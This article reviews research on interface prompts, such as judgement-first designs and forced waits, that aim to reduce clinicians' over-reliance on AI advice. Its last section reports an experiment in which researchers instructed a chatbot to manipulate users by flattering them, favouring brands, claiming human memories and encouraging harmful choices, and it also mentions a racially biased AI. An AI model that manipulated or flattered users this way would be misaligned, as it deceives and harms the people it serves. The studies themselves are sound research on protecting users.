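# Interactive prompts to reduce clinicians' over-reliance on AI

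## Over-reliance on AI in medicine and how it is measured

Medical AI systems mark suspicious areas on scans, warn of drug interactions and propose diagnoses. Some of this advice is wrong, and clinicians accept some of the wrong advice. Designers add interactive prompts to the software to make acceptance less automatic. For example, a prompt may require the clinician to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, answer a question about the case, or confirm having read a warning. Researchers have tested such prompts in laboratory experiments, trials with written patient cases and working clinics, with mixed results.

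Interest in prompts follows from a change in the clinician's job, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes as a shift from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output. A physician who once made a diagnosis now reads one and accepts, rejects or revises it. Hospitals that work this way rely on the reviewer to catch the AI's errors. AHRQ doubts that reviewers do so consistently, because people tend to monitor highly reliable automated systems poorly. If so, reviewers are likely to miss the rare errors that these systems make.

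### Terms

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adds "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A low rate of over-reliance or under-reliance alone doesn't show appropriate reliance, because a physician can avoid over-reliance by ignoring every recommendation and under-reliance by following every one.

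Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, is the usual explanation of over-reliance. Many papers use a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes in full. They describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked. Omission counts as over-reliance if one treats a missing flag as advice that nothing is wrong.

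Engineers and psychologists often use "shared decision" to mean one divided between clinician and AI, while clinicians usually mean one made with the patient. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, objects to the first sense. In his view, the AI may organise information and prompt the clinician to verify it, but it is not a co-decision-maker. The clinician remains responsible for the judgement and for bringing in the patient's values and preferences. The two senses are connected because an AI often has no access to what the patient wants, so its recommendation can be medically sound but wrong for that patient.

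### Evidence that clinicians accept wrong advice

Clinicians' over-reliance on computers is older than modern AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted false readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

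*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both omission errors, where users miss a problem the system fails to flag, and commission errors, where they act on a false alert. In the study, 120 Australian medical students prescribed for nine invented patients in a simulated hospital system. Every scenario included one drug that was dangerous for the patient. In some scenarios the system gave no alerts, in some it flagged the dangerous drug, and in some it flagged a safe drug but not the dangerous one. Students missed the dangerous drug 49.1% of the time without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. They also dropped the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert, compared with 7.4% without alerts. Students made these errors even though the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and had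 put a drug reference within easy reach.

In a widely cited 2023 demonstration of over-reliance, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast-imaging findings that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each image appeared beside a suggested category that was presented as an AI's, though the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

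| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, and their difference in skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong. Readers with more than 15 years' experience on average still got fewer than half of those cases right. Dratsch called the effect on highly experienced readers surprising in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study.

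The size of the drop should be interpreted with caution because ten correct suggestions in a row probably taught the radiologists to trust the system. The percentages also compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had incorrect ones, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats results from simulated reading experiments as signals to follow up rather than established effects.

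An experiment on corneal infection closes part of the gap, because participants judged each image alone before they saw the AI's classification. Maehara and colleagues set the AI to be wrong in 30% of cases. According to a 2025 summary by the trade outlet Ophthalmology360, non-specialists' accuracy fell from 54.5% to 31.6% when the AI was wrong. Corneal specialists' accuracy fell from 60.3% to 53.2%, a change that could be due to chance. The ophthalmologists' accuracy over all cases barely changed, from 75.2% to 75.9%, because the gains from correct advice roughly offset the losses from wrong advice. Someone who looked only at this average would conclude that the AI had almost no effect.

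It is unclear how much experience protects readers from over-relying on AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers, found that false alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. This contrasts with the mammography result, but both studies had only a few experts.

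Omission errors occur in imaging too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. An interface step that appears only when the AI raises an alert cannot prevent these errors, because there is no alert to trigger it.

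Unlike these tools, chatbots let clinicians ask questions, which might help them spot bad advice. Ong, Seo and colleagues tested this in *Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning* (2026), using 30 difficult eye cases from a medical journal. Ten ophthalmologists, ten residents and ten senior medical students worked both alone and in free conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Their mean accuracy rose from 45% alone to 60% with the model. The model alone scored 70%, and a fifth of the participants did worse with it than without it. In 58.6% of the failed collaborations, the model offered a wrong insight and the human accepted it.

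Clinicians' confidence rose and their mental effort fell whether their collaboration with the AI succeeded or failed. Greengrass adds that, in the same experiment, confidence rose without justification in about one in three cases. A clinician's certainty is therefore a poor indicator of whether the collaboration is failing. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one Ong and colleagues used, so clinicians get bad advice less often, but that doesn't show how they respond when they do get it.

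### Fast thinking, slow thinking and the diagnostic time-out

Most prompts are based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two modes. System 1 is fast and automatic, and works by recognising patterns. System 2 is slow, effortful and analytical. An experienced doctor uses System 1 to identify a familiar rash and System 2 to work through an odd set of blood results. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainee doctors, describes a common view in medicine that mistakes arise mainly in System 1 and that System 2 can correct them.

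Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, name two mistakes that are especially relevant here, anchoring (sticking to a first impression despite later evidence) and premature closure (settling on a conclusion before gathering enough evidence). They complain that most so-called decision support gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement. If doctors see that conclusion before forming a view, it can become the anchor.

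Medical educators taught techniques to counter hasty thinking long before chatbots. In a diagnostic time-out, the clinician stops before acting on a working diagnosis and asks what else it could be and which findings do not fit. The time-out is one of several cognitive forcing strategies, in which a doctor learns to recognise error-prone situations and deliberately switch to analytic reasoning. These strategies all depend on the doctor remembering to stop. With a cognitive forcing function, the interface instead interrupts quick acceptance and requires the user to think or act before going on.

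These techniques have had mixed results when used without AI, which ought to temper expectations. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a 2016 systematic review, cites evidence that reflective reasoning roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis among junior doctors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios, and that mental-health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. It also reports an experiment in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce students' diagnostic errors.

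Sánchez offers a reason for the inconsistency. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and slowing down doesn't fill those gaps. The results of Ong and colleagues fit this explanation. Working with the chatbot raised accuracy on cases that more than 47% of participants could solve unaided, but didn't significantly raise it on those that fewer than 30% could solve. Perhaps people need some understanding of a case before they can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. If they lack it, a prompt that makes them hesitate may lower their acceptance of all advice, including correct advice.

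Lyell and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information that contradicted a machine's advice but followed the advice anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Software can require users to click a button or open a page, but this doesn't ensure that they think about the information.

Designers have nevertheless turned the time-out into several kinds of interface step:

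- The clinician records an opinion before the AI's appears, which is a judgement-first design.
- The AI's advice arrives after a delay or only on request, as in two of the three prompts that a Harvard team tested in 2021.
- The clinician answers a question about the case or gives a reason for the decision.
- When clinician and AI disagree, the software asks the clinician to reconsider or to take explicit responsibility.
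- A warning stays on the screen until the clinician responds. In its strictest form, the hard stop, it blocks the next step until the clinician changes the order or gives an accepted response, at the risk of alert fatigue if warnings are many.

Like an interactive prompt, a nudge such as a colour or an accuracy rating beside the AI's answer aims to reduce over-reliance, but it steers clinicians' attention without requiring them to act.

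None of these steps suits every situation. Greengrass favours asking clinicians for a provisional view first, but he would let them decline. He would skip this step when a delay could harm the patient, as in a suspected stroke.

### Measuring over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, a researcher has to know when the advice was wrong and what the clinician would have done without it. The most direct way is to record the clinician's answer before and after the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. In those cases, it measures over-reliance as how often users switch to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as how often they do not switch when the AI is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also sorts cases by whether the first answer was right, and counts only changes from a correct answer to a wrong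 one as over-reliance.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time, and so gave up a correct answer in about one case in three.

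Physicians were much more likely to keep their correct answer when they judged that no cited source supported the AI's wrong one (23 of 25 cases) than when they judged that a source did (8 of 23). All of them had to rate the sources, but this forced check of the evidence offered little protection when they judged that a source supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and no comparison group skipped the ratings.

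In research on prompts, two-step measurement may change the behaviour it is meant to record, because asking for an answer before showing the advice is itself a judgement-first design. Researchers can avoid this by comparing cases with wrong advice to cases with no advice, as Lyell and colleagues did when they gave every student scenarios of both kinds. Alternatively, they can count every answer that matches the AI's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, uses this second method, which also counts residents who would have made the same mistake unaided.

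Many studies measure only whether human and AI together do better than the human alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this comparison does not quantify over-reliance or under-reliance. Knowing how often people follow the AI is not enough either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Every decision is correct if the person overrides exactly the wrong recommendations, but if the person overrides only right ones, just a third of decisions on yes-or-no questions are correct.

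In a hypothetical example, clinicians follow 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice without a prompt, and 90% and 40% with one. The prompt has cut over-reliance by a third, and a paper might well report it as a success. The table gives the number of correct decisions in 100 cases, assuming that clinicians always reach the right answer when they reject wrong advice and a wrong answer when they reject right advice. Correct decisions are therefore the cases where they follow right advice or reject wrong advice.

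| Cases in which the AI is right | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66.5 + 12 = 78.5 | 63 + 18 = 81 |
| 80 | 76 + 8 = 84 | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| 90 | 85.5 + 4 = 89.5 | 81 + 6 = 87 |

The prompt prevents 20 errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice and causes 5 for every 100 pieces of right advice. The two conditions therefore produce the same number of errors when the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. The prompt reduces total errors when the AI is less accurate than that and increases them when it is more accurate. With an AI that is right in 95 of 100 cases, a prompt would have to prevent 19 percentage points of over-reliance for each point of under-reliance it caused to avoid increasing total errors.

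The assumptions also overstate the prompt's benefit, because a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. Participants in Ong's experiment did so unaided less than half the time. If rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer only half the time, the break-even point drops from 80 cases in 100 to about 67.

Dratsch and Maehara both made their AI wrong in 30% of test cases, a sensible choice when researchers need enough errors to study. A prompt tested under those conditions could gain 2.5 correct decisions per 100, as in the first row of the table, but lose the same number in a clinic whose AI is right 90% of the time. Some errors also do more harm than others. A breast-screening service might accept several needless recalls to avoid one missed cancer, so it would want the prompt even if total correct decisions fell. To make that choice, it needs to know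 how many errors of each kind the prompt prevents and causes.

A study of a prompt should report how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, how often they rejected right advice, and how often the AI was right. With all three figures, a hospital can recalculate the prompt's net effect for its own AI. Few evaluations come close to reporting all three. Chanda and colleagues call accuracy alone an inadequate endpoint and cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

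## Three prompts that make people think first: the 2021 Harvard experiment

The use of cognitive forcing functions against over-reliance on AI goes back to an online experiment about food. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such functions with plain AI explanations and with no AI. The 199 participants were members of the public, not clinicians. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not raise overall accuracy, and later experiments have not always reproduced that reduction. Researchers have since tried one of the three, the judgement-first design, with physicians.

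### From medical training to software

Cognitive forcing began as something for doctors to learn. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that training in these strategies could "inoculate" clinicians against diagnostic error. In *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede described forcing functions that range widely in strength, from removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, so nobody there can give one by mistake, to cues that merely encourage the right response. They also mentioned emergency physicians who don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, which is a judgement-first design without a computer. Croskerry and his colleagues knew of no published example of this practice, and they called debiasing in general "an inexact science".

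Buçinca and colleagues tried cognitive forcing because explanations had not solved over-reliance. In earlier experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations still followed its wrong advice, and in some they followed it more than people who saw none. Designers had hoped that users would notice when the AI's reasons were bad, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely make the effort to check each explanation. They form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. If this is right, better explanations won't help much until something makes people read them. Earlier researchers had already tried delaying an algorithm's answer and asking people to decide first, but the team knew of no intervention designed specifically to reduce over-reliance on AI and shown to work.

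### The meal task and the three prompts

Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement from a second list of about ten. The best replacement was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. Someone guessing would pick the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both right 1% of the time.

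The AI was a simulation, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised and offered four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and a flavour similarity. To calculate similarity, the researchers divided the number of flavour molecules that two ingredients share by the number found in either. They ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of similarity and carbohydrate reduction, an average that is high only when both are high.

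The simulated AI was right three times out of four. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was low in carbohydrates. For example, it might have missed the pasta and suggested replacing the tomatoes. A participant who looked at the photograph had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

In the two comparison designs, the advice and its explanation appeared immediately. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs gave the same advice and explanation, but not straight away:

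- **On demand.** Participants saw the meal, the two menus and a button marked "See AI's suggestion". The advice appeared only if they clicked. The researchers expected people to pay more attention to advice they had asked for.
- **Update.** Participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers hoped that a disagreement would make people curious about the AI's reasons.
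- **Wait.** For 30 seconds, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image. The delay was artificial, and its purpose was to give people time to form their own idea and then test the explanation against it.

Only the update design required participants to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants in the wait condition could spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else, and those in the on-demand condition could click the button immediately.

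The team recruited 260 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each of three batches got a $3 bonus. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was practice, and three of the other twelve came with wrong advice. The researchers excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who saw only exploratory designs that the paper does not report.

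### Effects on over-reliance and accuracy

Buçinca and colleagues report averages for the two kinds of design, plain explanations and forcing functions, and not for each prompt separately.

| Measure | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
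| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing functions cut over-reliance on the AI in choosing the ingredient by 16 percentage points, or a quarter, but participants still followed the wrong advice almost half the time. People found the right ingredient in 49% of these questions without AI, but in only 8% with wrong advice and a plain explanation. The forcing functions recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to the wrong advice. On the full decision, ingredient and replacement together, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

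The three prompts did not differ significantly from one another. Participants made 663 decisions with wrong advice, or roughly 130 for each of the five designs that included AI. That is too few to detect a modest difference, so a designer can't use this experiment to choose among a delay, a button and a request to answer first.

The researchers had also predicted that forcing would improve performance across all questions, but it did not. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with plain explanations, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they found it 27% of the time with forcing and 8% with plain explanations. We can therefore estimate that when the AI was right, they found it about 67% of the time with forcing (57 = 0.75 × 67 + 0.25 × 27) and 72% with plain explanations (56 = 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 8).

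By this estimate, forcing prevented 19 errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice and caused 5 for every 100 pieces of right advice. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 79% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, there would be between two and three fewer correct answers per 100 with forcing. The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be due to chance, but a small loss on right advice would explain why the total did not change despite the large gain on wrong advice.

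### Effectiveness and user approval

After each block, participants rated the system from 1 to 5. They found the forcing designs more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though both differences could be due to chance. On average, they rated the task about as difficult with forcing (2.84) as with plain explanations (2.86), and more difficult without AI (3.66).

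Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their evidence is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse, and those who found the task more difficult were better at finding the right ingredient. But people who are inclined to trust computers will probably rate any AI highly and follow its bad advice, whatever the interface. If so, the correlations reflect differences between people as well as between designs. A trade-off is plausible, since thinking takes effort, but the direct comparison of ratings supports it only for complexity.

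An earlier trial, which did not involve AI, had the opposite result. Users liked the forcing function, but it did not work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten written cases with or without a compulsory checklist. Its questions included whether they were sure and what the worst case might be. Participants solved an average of 2.8 cases with the checklist and 3.1 without it. In separate interviews, doctors welcomed the tool and felt that it made them more thoughtful. The trial was small because about three-quarters of the responses were incomplete or unusable. Checklist users did not take significantly longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some clicked through it. A staff survey about a new prompt can therefore tell a hospital whether clinicians are likely to tolerate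 it, but not whether it prevents errors.

### Need for cognition and fairness

Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Buçinca and colleagues used four such statements and split their participants at the median score to see whether forcing helped both halves equally.

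| Response when the AI was wrong | Plain explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: followed the wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% |
| High need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| High need for cognition: got both choices right | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the wrong choice of ingredient | 50% | 37% |
| Low need for cognition: found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
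| Low need for cognition: got both choices right | 3% | 6% |

People high in the trait gained more on every measure. For finding the right ingredient, the high group gained 21 points and the low group gained 17, and both gains were statistically significant. The gap was wider for the full decision and for over-reliance, where only the high group improved significantly. But the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

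People who enjoy thinking followed the wrong advice more often than people low in need for cognition. The latter were not more discerning, because they more often chose a third ingredient that was also wrong. With plain explanations, both groups found the right ingredient less than 10% of the time.

Forcing may unfairly widen an existing gap. Over all questions, the high group found the right ingredient 67% of the time and the low group 44%. Buçinca and colleagues say that tools that mostly help people who are already ahead create "intervention-generated inequalities". In medicine, this inequality would also affect patients, because how well a prompt protected them would depend on how much their doctor enjoyed thinking hard.

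Another problem with the on-demand design is that people low in need for cognition seldom request AI help, as Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For them, the design is close to having no AI. They avoid bad advice but also miss good advice, and people without AI did much worse overall in the meal experiment.

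One remedy is to use stricter prompts for people with a low need for cognition, who might also accept them. In the 2021 experiment, this group trusted the forcing designs and the plain explanations equally, at 3.93 out of 5. The high group, which had gained more from forcing, trusted it less than plain explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and liked it less. In the 2024 study, Buçinca and colleagues trained software on records of earlier decisions to choose among four kinds of support, based on the user's need for cognition, the AI's uncertainty and other factors. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, versions designed to improve accuracy led to better decisions in both groups. A hospital that copied this system would need a personality score for every clinician, and staff might well object.

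Other evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also found that people high in the trait gained more from AI explanations, in two experiments where participants looked for shortest paths or corrected spelling. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing functions failed, particularly among people low in the trait. By contrast, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that the trait had no significant effect on trust or reliance among 223 dermatologists. All the dermatologists judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't show whether the trait changes how well forcing works.

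### What would carry over to a clinic

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single task in which mistakes did no harm. They still expect the result to apply widely, because experts also use mental shortcuts and fall for the same biases. That is a good reason to expect doctors to over-rely on AI, as radiologists did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but a weaker reason to expect the same prompts to help doctors.

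Doctors may not start with the same level of reliance on AI as the public. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with AI advice that was right in 19 of 24 cases. They switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up a correct answer 14% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. In total, they stuck with a wrong answer despite good advice 1,245 times and abandoned a right answer after bad advice 82 times. A prompt that made these doctors more sceptical would address over-reliance, which was much the smaller problem. Answering first may have made them more stubborn, but the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues also answered first and were much more willing to adopt correct advice.

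Clinical errors can also be harder to see than those in the meal task. Half of the participants without AI found the ingredient that the AI had missed, but a junior doctor looking again at a faint lesion may still not recognise it.

Time is a more obvious difference. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that time pressure speeds people up more with some kinds of AI assistance than with others, so results from comparing designs without a deadline may not hold under one. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital who screen diabetic patients for eye damage while the patients wait for their results. The hospital's AI colours each image green, yellow or red by the number of lesions it detects. When every image was green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each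 instead of 15, which saves over a minute and a half per patient at ten images each.

Bach and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that hid the colours until they had recorded an assessment. One pointed out that she would then have to analyse every image "as new". That would remove the time saving, and much of the hospital's reason for buying the AI. Judging first need not take longer where clinicians already examine every image in full. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often but took no more time.

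Doctors might engage with a prompt more seriously than the Mechanical Turk workers in the experiment did, because a doctor answers for harm to a patient, while a worker who picks the wrong ingredient loses at most a chance of a $3 bonus. Croskerry and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better when they know they will have to justify their answers. But doctors might already be so careful that a prompt adds little. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that professionals in high-stakes work will tolerate such friction better than consumers.

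The Danish ophthalmologists' responses only partly support this prediction. Three of the six could not imagine the prompts making them more accurate, while the other three thought the prompts would, but would also slow them down. One refused to write a justification for each abnormality. Several felt that the AI was now checking them, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. But four thought it would help to see the AI's finding after they had recorded that an eye was healthy, and all six thought the prompts would be useful for training beginners. Bach and colleagues collected these opinions about a prototype and did not measure accuracy.

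A clinic could copy all three Harvard prompts, but it could not count on the same 16-point reduction in over-reliance. The participants in the experiment were unhurried and were looking for visible mistakes by an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time.

The effect might also fade with repeated use. Participants encountered each prompt 13 times, including the practice question, and a screening doctor might encounter it that often in one morning. The 30-second wait seems especially likely to lose its effect, because clinicians would soon learn to spend it on something else. Bach and colleagues recommend switching prompts on periodically, which would save time and might keep doctors alert during long sessions. The Harvard participants encountered their prompt on every question, so it is unknown whether occasional prompts would reduce over-reliance.

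## Experiments in which forced reflection did not help

Forced reflection has also failed to improve people's decisions, including in an experiment on psychiatric emergencies. *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) studied how 373 people judged the risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who cite the experiment, write that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, but do not say whether the participants were clinicians, what the prompts were, how the AI was biased or how large the differences were. The result is a reason not to assume that the reduction in over-reliance found by Buçinca and colleagues will carry over to medicine, but designers can't learn from it which prompt to avoid.

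Three further experiments, all outside medicine, involved a manipulative chatbot, AI-written plans for office tasks, and puzzles with partly explained answers. Their participants came from the crowdworking site Prolific, so the results show how prompts can fail but not how often they would fail with doctors.

### Biased advice about psychiatric emergencies

A biased AI makes errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients than on others. A recommendation to call the police may look reasonable for any single patient, and the bias is visible only when someone compares similar emergencies involving patients from different groups. A prompt that makes the user think harder about one case doesn't provide that comparison, which may be one reason forced reflection is weak against bias.

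An earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), tested a different remedy, changing the form of the AI's advice. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often if the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the AI instead gave a descriptive flag, which describes the case without recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

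The flag was a change of wording that required no extra step from the user. It protected people, while three forcing interventions in the experiment by Vejandla and colleagues did not. The two experiments may have differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that wording works better than forcing, but it suggests that designers should look at how the AI phrases its advice before they add a step to counteract it.

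### A warning with and without a required reply

The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues offers the clearest comparison between a prompt that demands a response and one that doesn't. They built AI Watchdog, a program that reads a user's conversation with a chatbot and warns them about manipulation. An animated dog beside the chat barks when the program detects a problem. The researchers then asked 150 US adults to use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation.

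The chatbot was usually helpful, but the researchers had instructed it to manipulate the user at five fixed points in each task. At each point it flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic the user hadn't asked about, or encouraged something harmful. The user then made a decision. For example, the chatbot called one hotel "a boutique gem" and described another in one plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more. Both hotels were real, and participants could look them up.

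The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five conditions. One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups got no briefing, but the dog barked during the conversation and displayed a question about what the chatbot had just written. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply, which could be anything, before continuing.

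| Condition | Steered recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged by the user |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a warning that users could dismiss was the only intervention that significantly reduced compliance, by 18 percentage points. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the people who got this warning. People who had to reply to the warning did not differ significantly from the unprotected group or from those who could dismiss it, although the researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would protect people best.

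The experiment had only 30 people per group, so its estimates are imprecise and it does not show that a warning with a required reply is useless. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true reduction from this warning between zero and about 18 points, so an effect as large as the one in the Harvard experiment is compatible with the data.

Two pairs of groups in the experiment differed only in whether participants had to write something, and the writing did not clearly help in either pair. When the pairs are combined, compliance was about 4 points higher with writing than without it. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so writing might have lowered compliance, but by 3 points at most. The combined estimate is rough because one group wrote during the conversation and the other beforehand. Still, on this evidence, a designer who already has a well-timed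 warning would have little reason to make users write a response to it.

The number of interruptions may have mattered. Judging by the program's error counts, participants saw about 13 warnings in 28 exchanges, and roughly four of those were mistaken, appearing where the researchers had planned no manipulation. People who must write a reply to every warning, even the mistaken ones, have good reason to start typing anything that dismisses it. Requiring a reply might work better if warnings were rare and accurate.

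Also, complying with a suggestion is over-reliance only when the suggestion is bad. Recommending the worse hotel was bad advice by any ordinary standard, but a suggestion that follows a compliment may be sensible. Because the measure counted only steered decisions, it can't show whether the warnings also put people off good suggestions. A hospital would need to know that before copying the design.

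Participants rarely flagged manipulation themselves, and 80% never did. The warning that users could dismiss changed their decisions without increasing flags or later reports of manipulation, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues infer that resisting manipulation is distinct from recognising it. The reports are better evidence for this than the flags, because people whose screen already showed a barking dog as a warning had little need to flag the same message.

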